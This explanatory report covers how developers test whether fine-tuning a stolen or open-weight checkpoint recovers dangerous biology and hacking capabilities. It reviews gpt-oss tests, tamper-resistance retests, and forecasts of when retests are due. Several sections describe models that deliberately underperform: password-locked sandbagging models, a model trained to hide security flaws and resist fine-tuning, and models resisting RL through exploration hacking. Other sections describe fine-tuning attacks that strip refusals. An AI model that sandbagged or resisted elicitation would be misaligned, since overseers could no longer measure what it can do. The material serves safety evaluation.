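OpenAI supported its case for release with two comparisons. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, which was itself below the High threshold, and it added little to what people could already do with open-weight models. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to High capability. The comparison with o3 is fairly convincing because gpt-oss had received specialised training and o3 had not. But it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and on the test having come close to what a real adversary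 could achieve.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had told reviewers it would consider only proposals about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and only if its staff could carry them out within 14 business days with data they could obtain. Those terms probably excluded slower work, such as long continued pretraining or laboratory studies with novices. METR's review of the method doesn't imply that it endorsed the release.

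### What a short fine-tuning run predicts about other attacks

Evaluators can't try every attack, so it would help to know whether the results of one attack predict the results of others. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 attacks. Five searched for prompts that would draw out a suppressed ability. The other six changed the model's weights or internal activations. These included fine-tuning on harmless text, fine-tuning on biology papers, and pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

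The team applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved checkpoints during unlearning. Together with one public model, this gave them 65 models. They measured how much each attack raised a model's score on WMDP-Bio. The better of two short attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

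Short fine-tuning therefore usually overestimates how vulnerable a model is to prompts. It is not a guaranteed upper limit, since prompts did better than fine-tuning on one model in the first comparison and on five in the second. The list of contributions in the paper's final version mistakenly describes fine-tuning as overestimating a model's *robustness* to unseen prompt attacks, but the results and the rest of the paper support the opposite reading.

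The same score is only a lower limit on the capability that someone who holds the weights could recover, because Che and colleagues trained for at most 16 steps and a thief can train for much longer. An evaluator could reasonably use a short run to estimate what customers might extract from a model through prompts, but not to conclude that a checkpoint would be safe if stolen.

Attacks of different kinds also overlapped, with three underlying patterns explaining 89% of the variation in their success across the 65 models. The main pattern separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, so after a few prompt attacks, an evaluator will probably learn more from one such fine-tuning run than from another prompt attack. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved more like the prompt attacks. Their success rose and fell with that of prompts the team had held back, so they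 are better for ranking models by their vulnerability to prompts.

The short runs worked because the knowledge was still in the weights. With a single training step, the team raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. A checkpoint never trained on the subject would not improve this quickly, so a flat score after 16 steps can mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it needs more training. The team ran similar experiments on nine other versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning overcame the refusals of all eight, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of attacks on the weights predicted the success of prompt attacks.

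### From raw scores to a recovered share

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator has 200 questions with written answers and gives each model one attempt per question. The evaluator fine-tunes every model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after, by seed | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 1 | 0.5% |
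| Filtered model | 10 | 26, 30, 28, 32, 24 | 14% |
| Older finished model | 22 | 52, 56, 50, 58, 54 | 27% |
| Checkpoint | 24 | 66, 72, 58, 70, 64 | 33% |
| Finished version of the checkpoint | 40 | 108, 114, 104, 112, 112 | 55% |

The checkpoint scored 12% before fine-tuning and 33% after, so its uplift is 21 points. The finished version scored 55% after the same fine-tuning, so the checkpoint's recovered share is 21 / (55 − 12), or 49%.

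The checkpoint scored 33%, 36%, 29%, 35% and 32% with the five seeds, a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 1.2 points. For five runs, a 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors, or 3.4 points, either way. The mean score is therefore between about 29.6% and 36.4%, and the uplift between 17.6 and 24.4 points.

The same calculation puts the finished version between 52.5% and 57.5%. Pairing the lowest checkpoint score with the highest reference score gives a recovered share of 39%, and the opposite pairing gives 60%. This range is a little too wide, because both errors will rarely be at their largest at once, but it is simple to calculate and cautious.

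The variation between seeds doesn't include the error from the choice of exam questions. With 200 questions and a score of 33%, this choice adds a standard error of up to 3.3 points, more than twice the error from the seeds. Together, the two errors put the checkpoint's score on the wider subject between about 26% and 40%. More seeds would barely narrow this range, so the evaluator should put any remaining effort into writing more questions.

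In the comparison runs, the model with random weights stayed near zero, so shortcuts in the data explain almost none of the score. The filtered model gained 9 points from the same data, so perhaps 12 of the checkpoint's 21 points reflect what it had learned in pretraining. This split is rough because a model that knows the basics also learns new facts faster. The older model, whose risk the developer has already accepted, reached 27%. Stealing the checkpoint would therefore gain an adversary about 6 points over the older model, or roughly 3 to 9 points given the variation between seeds.

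An adversary can also fine-tune with several seeds and keep the best model, which in this example is the second, at 36%. The evaluator should retest that model on new questions to remove the effect of luck, and report the new score next to the mean.

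## Finding out whether the test understates recovery

A successful fine-tuning run shows that an adversary with the same resources could recover the capability. A failed run is harder to interpret, because either the checkpoint lacks the capability or the evaluator trained it badly. For example, when Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking and it barely improved, they had to examine the model's failures to find out why.

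How reassuring a failure is depends on how often the test succeeds when there is something to recover. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the adversary could reach a dangerous level, and q the probability that the test would then reach it too. If the test never raises a false alarm, a failed run lowers the probability from p to

p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

If a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden ability, and fine-tuning would recover that ability 90% of the time, a failed run lowers the chance that the model has it to 9%. If fine-tuning would recover it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41% after a failed run. Evaluators rarely know this recovery rate, but they can look for signs of a bad run, and they can try the test on a model whose hidden ability they know.

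### What can go wrong in a run

| Cause of failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too low | Training loss barely falls | A wider range of rates |
| Learning rate too high | Training loss jumps in the first steps | Lower rates or a gentler start |
| Too few steps | The score is still rising when training stops | Twice as many steps |
| Unlucky random seed | Repeated runs give very different scores | At least five seeds |
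| Unlucky data order | Scores change when the examples are shuffled | A new order for each run |
| Unsuitable prompt format | Written answers are right but the scoring program marks them wrong | Several formats, and a person reading the answers |
| Damage to general ability | Scores on unrelated tests fall too | Milder training |
| RL never earns a reward | All attempts at a problem fail | Easier problems, partial credit, or SFT first |

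Training loss helps to distinguish bad training from missing ability. If it hardly falls, the model hasn't learned the examples, and the run is almost no evidence about the checkpoint. If it falls nearly to zero while the score on new questions stays flat, the model has probably memorised the examples, and more varied ones might help. A flat score is good evidence of a missing ability only when training went well and the examples were plentiful and varied.

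The number of settings tried also matters. Suppose 5% of the plausible combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, would recover the capability. Trying five combinations at random gives a 23% chance of finding one that works, and trying 40 gives an 87% chance. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the range was too narrow.

Under RL, some of Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints failed with one seed and succeeded with another. A model could also resist RL by avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that did this on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Such resistance is probably a smaller concern for a pretraining checkpoint than for a finished model.

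### Small changes that overturned published results

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how fragile negative results can be, by retesting two defences whose developers had reported that fine-tuning could not easily undo them. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that Llama 2 7B trained this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR (tamper attack resistance) combines unlearning with training against simulated attacks. Its developers reported that a version of Llama 3 8B trained with TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology.

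| Defence | Change to the original test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Five random data orders instead of one fixed order | At two learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
| TAR | Five seeds for each of three original attacks | The best run of each attack scored over 60% on WMDP-Bio, where the original scores were about 25%, 45% and 25% |
| TAR | A slower start and a gradually falling learning rate | The attack worked consistently |
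| Both | A widely used training program instead of the developers' own | The attacks were generally more stable and more successful |
| TAR, first version | Chat formatting, with answers taken from the full text | The score rose from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning |

The developers had not misreported their results, since their original scores fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found. But each score came from a single run, results varied widely between runs, and an adversary can repeat the attack.

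The training curves explained part of TAR's apparent strength. The first few weight updates were so large that the training loss jumped, and they probably broke the model. When Qi and colleagues made the first steps smaller, the loss fell smoothly. An evaluator who sees such a jump should stabilise the training before drawing conclusions about the model's capabilities.

TAR had also damaged the model before any attack. The model's GSM8K score was 74 without TAR and below 5 with it, and the TAR version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. A model this damaged will also do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem affects unlearning, where a random or destructive change to the weights can look like a robust defence because the model's abilities have collapsed.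 Evaluators therefore need to test general ability both before and after the attack.

An average over many attacks can hide one that succeeds. "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" reported TAR's mean result over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. An adversary will use whichever attack works, so the result of the strongest attack matters more than the average.

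These models had finished training and already had the knowledge. Changing the seed can't give a half-trained checkpoint facts it hasn't been trained on, but the same mistakes can still hide what it has learned.

### Better-tuned and longer attacks

Two studies from 2026 tested many more defences. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted only those that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. A scoring model rated how fully and usefully each attacked model answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised this rating above 0.74.

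Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful settings sometimes picked a model that complied with every request but had lost most of its knowledge. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

A weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But after a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences in the trial, tuned or not.

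The study covers refusal-based defences, so it can't show how well tuning recovers missing knowledge. It also gives no simple rule for unfinished models. After attacks, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base models, while post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

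Four of the runs at the highest learning rate show that the defences did not all fail in the same way. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
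| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was harmful and more capable than before. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 left a model that did barely better than guessing, which would be of little use. VAA on Zephyr was the one clear case of resistance, but the defence had already removed much of the model's ability, since the undefended Zephyr scored 0.66. Three passes is also a limited attack, as Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge. Each run used a single seed, and the passes repeated the same examples, so the study doesn't show what a larger dataset would achieve.

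One recommended check, from earlier research on attacks against machine-learning models, is to plot success against the number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps doesn't increase success. For a security estimate, the plot should extend as far as the adversary's budget allows.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

An evaluator can measure how good a test is by applying it to a model whose hidden ability is known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7B models to do well on a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning the models on prompts without the password.

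| Task and training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics, SFT on good solutions | A single example was often enough to recover most of the ability |
| Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, SFT on correct answers | A few hundred examples recovered most of it |
| Explaining errors in code, SFT on reference explanations | Improved quickly, but never reached the hidden level |
| Any of these tasks, SFT on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Better than Llama 7B, but often far below the hidden level, however many examples |
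| Programming, RL | Recovered most of the ability |
| Mathematics, RL | Did worse, because the locked model rarely found a correct solution to learn from |

MMLU probably took more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. On the error-explanation task, the models probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. When the team used examples from a model trained to do the task in the same way as the locked one, scores came very close to the hidden level. An evaluator who writes excellent examples in a style the checkpoint can't imitate may therefore underestimate its capability.

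The examples didn't have to cover the whole hidden ability. Training on 512 problems from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Training on programming also helped with mathematics, and vice versa, even when the two had different passwords. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less even, so an evaluator can't assume that harmless chemistry questions will bring out everything a model knows about dangerous chemistry.

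Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than models with a naturally hidden ability, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained them specifically to do the hidden task well. In a trial with tiny models, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it through later fine-tuning. A test that can't unlock a password-locked model is clearly too weak, but one that can may still understate recovery in other models.

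Later researchers have tried to make the hidden ability harder to restore. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit breaking to a password lock. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), on a programming task the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning. Circuit breaking also limited the method in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which changes activations instead of weights.

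Finke and colleagues built a harder test from a 35B model that finds security flaws in code. They trained it to report flaws that a weaker 8B model could find and to hide harder ones that the 8B model would miss. They then trained it further to keep hiding the hard flaws during simulated fine-tuning. The table gives the share of hard flaws each version reported.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After 64 steps on unrelated conversations | After 2 steps on the weaker model's answers about code |
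|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, hiding nothing | 71% | 32% | 24% |
| Password-locked | 1% | 31% | 61% |
| Model trained to resist fine-tuning | 0% | 3% | 8% |

In the first row, the original model lost more than half of its ability when fine-tuned on unrelated conversations, even though it had no password lock. This training recovered only 43% of the password-locked model's hidden ability when measured against the original model's 71%, but 98% when measured against the original model after it had the same training. The training removed the lock but also much of the underlying ability. The fine-tuned original model isn't always a good ceiling, however. After training on the weaker model's answers, it scored much lower than the password-locked one, so an evaluator should report both comparisons. The test used only 51 hard flaws, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

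The length of the training run also mattered. When trained on unrelated conversations, the resistant model reported at most 14% of hard flaws during the first 384 steps, then 40% after 512. With more steps it became incoherent, and by 1,024 it was missing most of the easy flaws too. An evaluator who stopped at 384 steps, or tested only at 1,024, would have missed the recovery.

Combining methods may work better. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of the hidden performance of password-locked models by using SFT on a weaker model's work, then RL with the weaker model as judge. Nobody has yet reported trying this on the model trained to resist fine-tuning.

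### Using a locked model to calibrate a test

The evaluator starts with a harmless skill that is about as hard as the dangerous one, and locks it behind a password in a copy of the checkpoint. A separate team then runs the planned fine-tuning test on the copy, with the same budget and without the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also withholds the password, on the grounds that an evaluator who knows it has no need to draw the ability out. Neither the fine-tuning data nor the final exam should include the questions used to create the lock.

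The recovered share is the locked model's gain from fine-tuning, divided by the gap between its original score and the score of an unlocked copy given the same fine-tuning. If the locked model scores 10% before fine-tuning and 40% after it, and the unlocked copy scores 50%, fine-tuning recovered 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75% of the hidden ability.

Repeating this with several locks gives a rough value for q, the chance that the test finds a skill that is there. If the evaluator counts restoring at least 90% as a success, and the test succeeds on four of five locked models, that suggests a q of 80%. With only five models, though, a 95% range runs from about 28% to 99%. If p was 50%, a failed test on the real checkpoint would lower it to 17% at a q of 80%, but only to about 42% at a q of 28%. The team should also be given a model that really lacks the skill, without being told which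 one it is, to see whether the test falsely reports a recovery.

Running the test on a locked model shows how well it restores an ability the model already has. A partly trained checkpoint may also have to learn the ability during fine-tuning, and the evaluator can check how well the method teaches by repeating a published experiment. One candidate is Sun and Dredze's experiment with the final OLMo 1B checkpoint, which scored 79% on sentence inference after fine-tuning. A team that reaches only 60% with the same checkpoint and data should improve its method before testing for dangerous abilities.

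### When the test overstates recovery

A high score can also mislead, for example when the fine-tuning data contains the answers. Suppose a checkpoint answers 80 of 200 exam questions correctly (40%) after fine-tuning. The evaluator then finds that 30 of the questions closely resemble training examples, and the checkpoint answered 27 of those correctly. It answered 53 of the other 170 correctly (31%), which is a better estimate of how well it handles unfamiliar material. A search for identical text will miss paraphrases, so the evaluator should also compare the facts each question tests with those in the training data. If a real adversary could get the same training data, the evaluator should report both scores.

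Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score just by teaching it how to take the test. This counts as recovery if the checkpoint already knew the answers and only had to learn to choose a letter. But if it learned that the longest option is usually correct, the gain will disappear outside the exam. One way to estimate the effect of format is to fine-tune another copy on questions of the same form about an unrelated subject. If that copy improves as much on the original test, the dangerous examples taught the first copy little about their subject.

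Even very small amounts of training can raise the score of a model that has no hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team had to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. The team fine-tuned models on a single example, expecting honest models to improve less than dishonest ones. This correctly exposed a password-locked model, but another model improved for reasons unrelated to deliberate underperformance, and the team continued to suspect it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the same type of poor answers the lock had taught them to give, and correctness still rose slightly on two of four tasks. A rise of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability unless control models improve less.

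Overstating recovery can lead a developer to pay for protection that a checkpoint doesn't need. It can also hide progress between checkpoints. If leaked answers raise every checkpoint's score to 60%, the evaluator may not notice that the later ones have learned much more.

### Checks for a reported negative result

A reviewer can ask these questions when an evaluator reports that fine-tuning did not recover a dangerous capability. If the report leaves several unanswered, the result is weak evidence of safety.

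- Did the training use as much computing and data as the assumed adversary could?
- Was the best learning rate inside the range tried, and did the training loss fall smoothly?
- Did the score stay flat when the evaluator doubled the number of steps?
- Did the evaluator use at least five seeds with different data orders, and report the best run as well as the average?
- Did anyone read the full answers, and try more than one prompt format?
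- How well did the model do on general tests before and after fine-tuning?
- If the evaluator used RL, on how many problems did the model ever earn a reward?
- Has the same procedure restored a known hidden ability, or matched a published gain?

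## Turning a checkpoint result into assumptions, margins and retest dates

A fine-tuning test can take weeks, and the model keeps training during the test. By the time the evaluator has a score, a thief could steal a later and probably better checkpoint. The score is therefore useful for security only if it supports a claim about every checkpoint that will exist before the next test.

### What an early result can predict

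Snell and colleagues fine-tuned early checkpoints to forecast when later models would start to succeed at a task when prompted. Because the forecast is about prompting, it shouldn't be used as a limit on what an adversary could get from the later model. In the invented exam used earlier to explain their formulas, a checkpoint with a loss of 1.90 scored 51 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. At a loss of 1.75, the model scored 30 when prompted and 63 after the same fine-tuning. The early score of 51 was therefore 21 points above what a customer could get from the later model by prompting it, but 12 points below what a thief could get by fine-tuning it. With further training, 51 would become too low a limit for customers as well, because the prompted score would pass it once the loss fell below about 1.49.

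To forecast what a thief could get from a later checkpoint, the evaluator has to fine-tune at least three earlier ones and extrapolate from their scores. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so with only two scores the evaluator couldn't estimate the forecast's error.

Flat scores are harder to extrapolate. If three fine-tuned checkpoints all score at chance, a line through them stays at chance however long the run continues, even though the score may be about to rise. A more sensitive measure doesn't always solve this. Snell and colleagues used one based on the probability of the correct answer, and on MMLU and CommonsenseQA they still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. Their forecasts worked between 1.9 and 4.3 times ahead in compute, and only for prompted scores. An evaluator with only flat results should probably retest before the run's compute has doubled.

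### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is training a 32B model on 10 trillion tokens over 100 days, or 0.1 trillion tokens a day. The developer assumes an adversary has $300,000 and could use a stolen checkpoint for six months before open-weight models caught up. Biologists advising the developer would consider the model dangerous if it completed 50% of a set of written tasks after fine-tuning.

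The evaluator fine-tunes three checkpoints to the limit of the adversary's budget. They score 20% at 1 trillion tokens, 25% at 2 trillion and 32% at 4 trillion, each with a standard error of 2 points. The score rises by about 6 points per doubling of the tokens, so the evaluator fits a straight line against the number of doublings, x, since 1 trillion tokens. The upper end of the forecast is

upper forecast = 25.7 + 6 × (x − 1) + 1.645 × 2 × √(1/3 + (x − 1)² / 2)

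The first term is the average of the three scores, and the second is the slope. The third is the uncertainty, which grows as the forecast moves away from the tested checkpoints. The 2 is the standard error, and the factor 1.645 sets the limit so that the true line has about a 5% chance of lying above it.

| Tokens | Best forecast | Upper forecast | Upper forecast plus allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
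| 4 trillion | 31.7% | 34.7% | 43.7% |
| 5.5 trillion | 34.4% | 38.3% | 47.3% |
| 6.9 trillion | 36.4% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 trillion | 39.6% | 45.3% | 54.3% |

The allowances add 9 points. Six are for better fine-tuning methods that might appear after a theft. To estimate this, the evaluator fine-tuned an old checkpoint with last year's methods and with this year's. The checkpoint scored 12 points higher with the newer methods, which suggests a gain of about 1 point a month, or 6 points over the six months. The other 3 points are for ability that the test fails to draw out, which the evaluator estimated from trials with password-locked models. Redwood Research accepts a test that misses some ability as long as a safety margin covers the shortfall.

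With the allowances included, the forecast reaches the danger threshold at 6.9 trillion tokens. By then the developer needs a new result, or it has to protect the weights as though the model were dangerous. If a test takes 10 days and tightening security takes another 4, the run processes 1.4 trillion tokens in that time, so the next test has to use a checkpoint saved by 5.5 trillion. The result for the 4-trillion-token checkpoint arrives only when the run reaches 5 trillion, which leaves five days to prepare the next test.

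Now suppose the adversary has $3 million, ten times as much. The evaluator repeats the fine-tuning with the larger budget, and each of the three scores rises by 5 points.

| | $300,000 | $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned scores at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens | 20%, 25%, 32% | 25%, 30%, 37% |
| Point by which the developer needs a new result | 6.9 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion tokens |
| Latest checkpoint for the next test | 5.5 trillion tokens | 3.1 trillion tokens |
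| Point at which the latest result arrives | 5 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |

With the larger budget, the next test would have been due before the evaluator saved the 4-trillion-token checkpoint. The developer would have to tighten security at once or pause the run. The 5 points are an assumption made for this example, and a real evaluator should measure the effect of a larger budget.

The richer adversary could also spend the money finishing the run. At the H100 prices used earlier, training a 32B model on a trillion tokens costs $400,000 to $600,000, so $3 million would pay for the last 5 to 7.5 trillion tokens. If that adversary had suitable text, the evaluator should treat a checkpoint stolen at 5 trillion tokens as equivalent to the finished model, whose forecast with allowances is 54.3%. With $300,000, the adversary could pay for at most the last 0.75 trillion tokens.

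The danger threshold matters as much as the budget. If the biologists had set it at 45%, the developer would again need a new result by 4.5 trillion tokens. Such thresholds are uncertain. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came close to some of the capability levels it had set in advance, and that it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. An evaluator should therefore calculate the retest date for more than one plausible threshold.

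The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. The score rose by 5 points in the first doubling and 7 in the second. If it rises by 9 in the next, the best forecast for the finished model is about 44%, rather than the 40% given by a straight line. Three noisy scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the formula's uncertainty covers only noise around a straight line. A fourth checkpoint would help more than additional seeds for the first three.

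### Writing the claim and deciding when it expires

In this example, until the run reaches 6.9 trillion tokens, an adversary with $300,000 and six months is unlikely to raise any stolen checkpoint to 50% on the biology tasks. This assumes that scores keep rising at the same rate per doubling, that methods improve by no more than a point a month, and that the adversary can't continue pretraining for long. Readers who doubt an assumption can change it and recalculate the date.

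Some events end the claim before its date.

| Event | Why the evaluator should retest |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the training data | The curve describes learning from the old mixture |
| The learning rate starts to fall | Scores may rise faster than the curve predicts |
| A new method does much better on an old checkpoint | It may use up the whole allowance for better methods |
| An automatic test during training jumps above its trend | The dangerous ability may have jumped too |
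| The assumed adversary gains money, data or skilled people | The fine-tuned scores no longer represent what they could achieve |

If the developer in the example planned to change the training data at 6 trillion tokens, the claim would expire then, even though it could last until 6.9 trillion based on the curve alone. The evaluator would need the next result by 6 trillion and would have to test another checkpoint soon after the change.

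Automatic tests can provide the warning of a jump. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that automatic benchmark comparisons take days, while a fuller assessment of whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack can take a couple of weeks. As with any test that relies only on prompting, flat scores are no reason to postpone a fine-tuning test.

### What company policies and the law cover

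Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months, even in the middle of a training run. The tests would include fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing, so a run with three times the computing and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. Google DeepMind later chose intervals of a sixfold increase and three months.

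Anthropic's policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold step between tests, a model that passed one test should not have become dangerous before the next. In the worked example, a fourfold step adds 12 points to the score and a sixfold step adds about 15.5, but the evaluator could allow only a 1.7-fold step between the last tested checkpoint and the next result. No fixed multiple is safe for every model, because the safe step depends on how close the model is to the threshold and how fast it is improving.

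The buffer proved hard to demonstrate. Anthropic (2026) describes an October 2024 review in its record of policy changes. In one subject, the company's methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it had not designed its tests to establish one and relied on rough predictions and past observations instead. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that evaluators wouldn't have to rush.

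Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, replaced much of this structure. The previous version, 2.2, listed the safeguards a model had to have at each capability level. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3.0 relies more on public reports and less on fixed requirements.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, plus any model used only inside the company that poses much greater risks than earlier ones from misaligned behaviour or from automating research. If Anthropic finds such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The schedule doesn't depend on how much compute a training run has used, and the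 required contents include capability evaluations but not fine-tuning.

These rules don't require a Risk Report to cover a half-trained model that nobody has started using, even if it could help with biological weapons after fine-tuning, though Anthropic may include it voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models. In the report's analysis of misaligned models, Anthropic also acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which would make any forecast from earlier checkpoints less reliable.

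Anthropic's policy treats stolen weights as a threat and recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, that argument should hold even against well-resourced groups and modified weights. The policy's example of such a group is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, which resembles the adversary that Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss. This standard is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to meet it alone, but an evaluator could still use the example to set the assumed adversary's budget and skills.

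OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and some internal uses where a model might evade human oversight. They do not cover a checkpoint that OpenAI has saved but not deployed, even though a thief could fine-tune it. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires.

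According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on the most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is far too long an interval for a checkpoint in the middle of training, since the whole run in the worked example takes 100 days.

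METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, finds that companies typically plan to test models during training, as well as before and after deployment. Those tests vary in whether they represent a thief who can fine-tune the weights. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide deployment, so developers can test for it close to release. Capabilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries need attention earlier, because such adversaries might steal the weights during training.

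Not releasing a model doesn't remove that risk. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such a pause prevents misuse by new customers, but the weights of any model already trained still exist, so the developer has to keep protecting them and updating its estimate of what a thief could do.

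### How often developers publish such tests

Few developers publish tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other case among frontier open-weight models. Most of the other models' technical reports don't mention tests of fine-tuning or other changes to the weights, and the field has no standard procedure for them. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may miss dangerous capabilities as a result. Developers may also be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on ordinary tests and fail as soon as someone modifies the model.

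Outsiders can run the missing test on an open-weight model after release, although by then the developer can't withdraw the copies. They depend on what the company reports if the model is closed. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models because they don't train special versions to be as good as possible at a dangerous task. According to the post, only OpenAI has committed to testing such versions, and there is limited public evidence that it has done so.

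One commenter on the post, whose team helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalls warning that the tests would be worse than useless if they never included fine-tuning. Everyone agreed and expected to add it eventually. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm. Companies may run more of these tests than they publish, but outsiders can't check.

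A developer could publish a useful result without releasing dangerous questions or training data. For the worked example, it would need to give the adversary's budget, the three scores with their uncertainty, the allowances and the date of the next test. If the exact scores were too sensitive, it could publish the distance from the threshold instead. Reviewers could then check the calculation and later see whether the forecast was right.

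### How strong an adversary to assume

The main argument for assuming a very strong adversary is that a developer can't undo a theft. It can relax its security later if it overestimated the adversary, but a stolen copy stays out of its control and may become more dangerous as methods improve. Published tests have also tended to use attacks that were too weak, as the retests of RepNoise and TAR showed.

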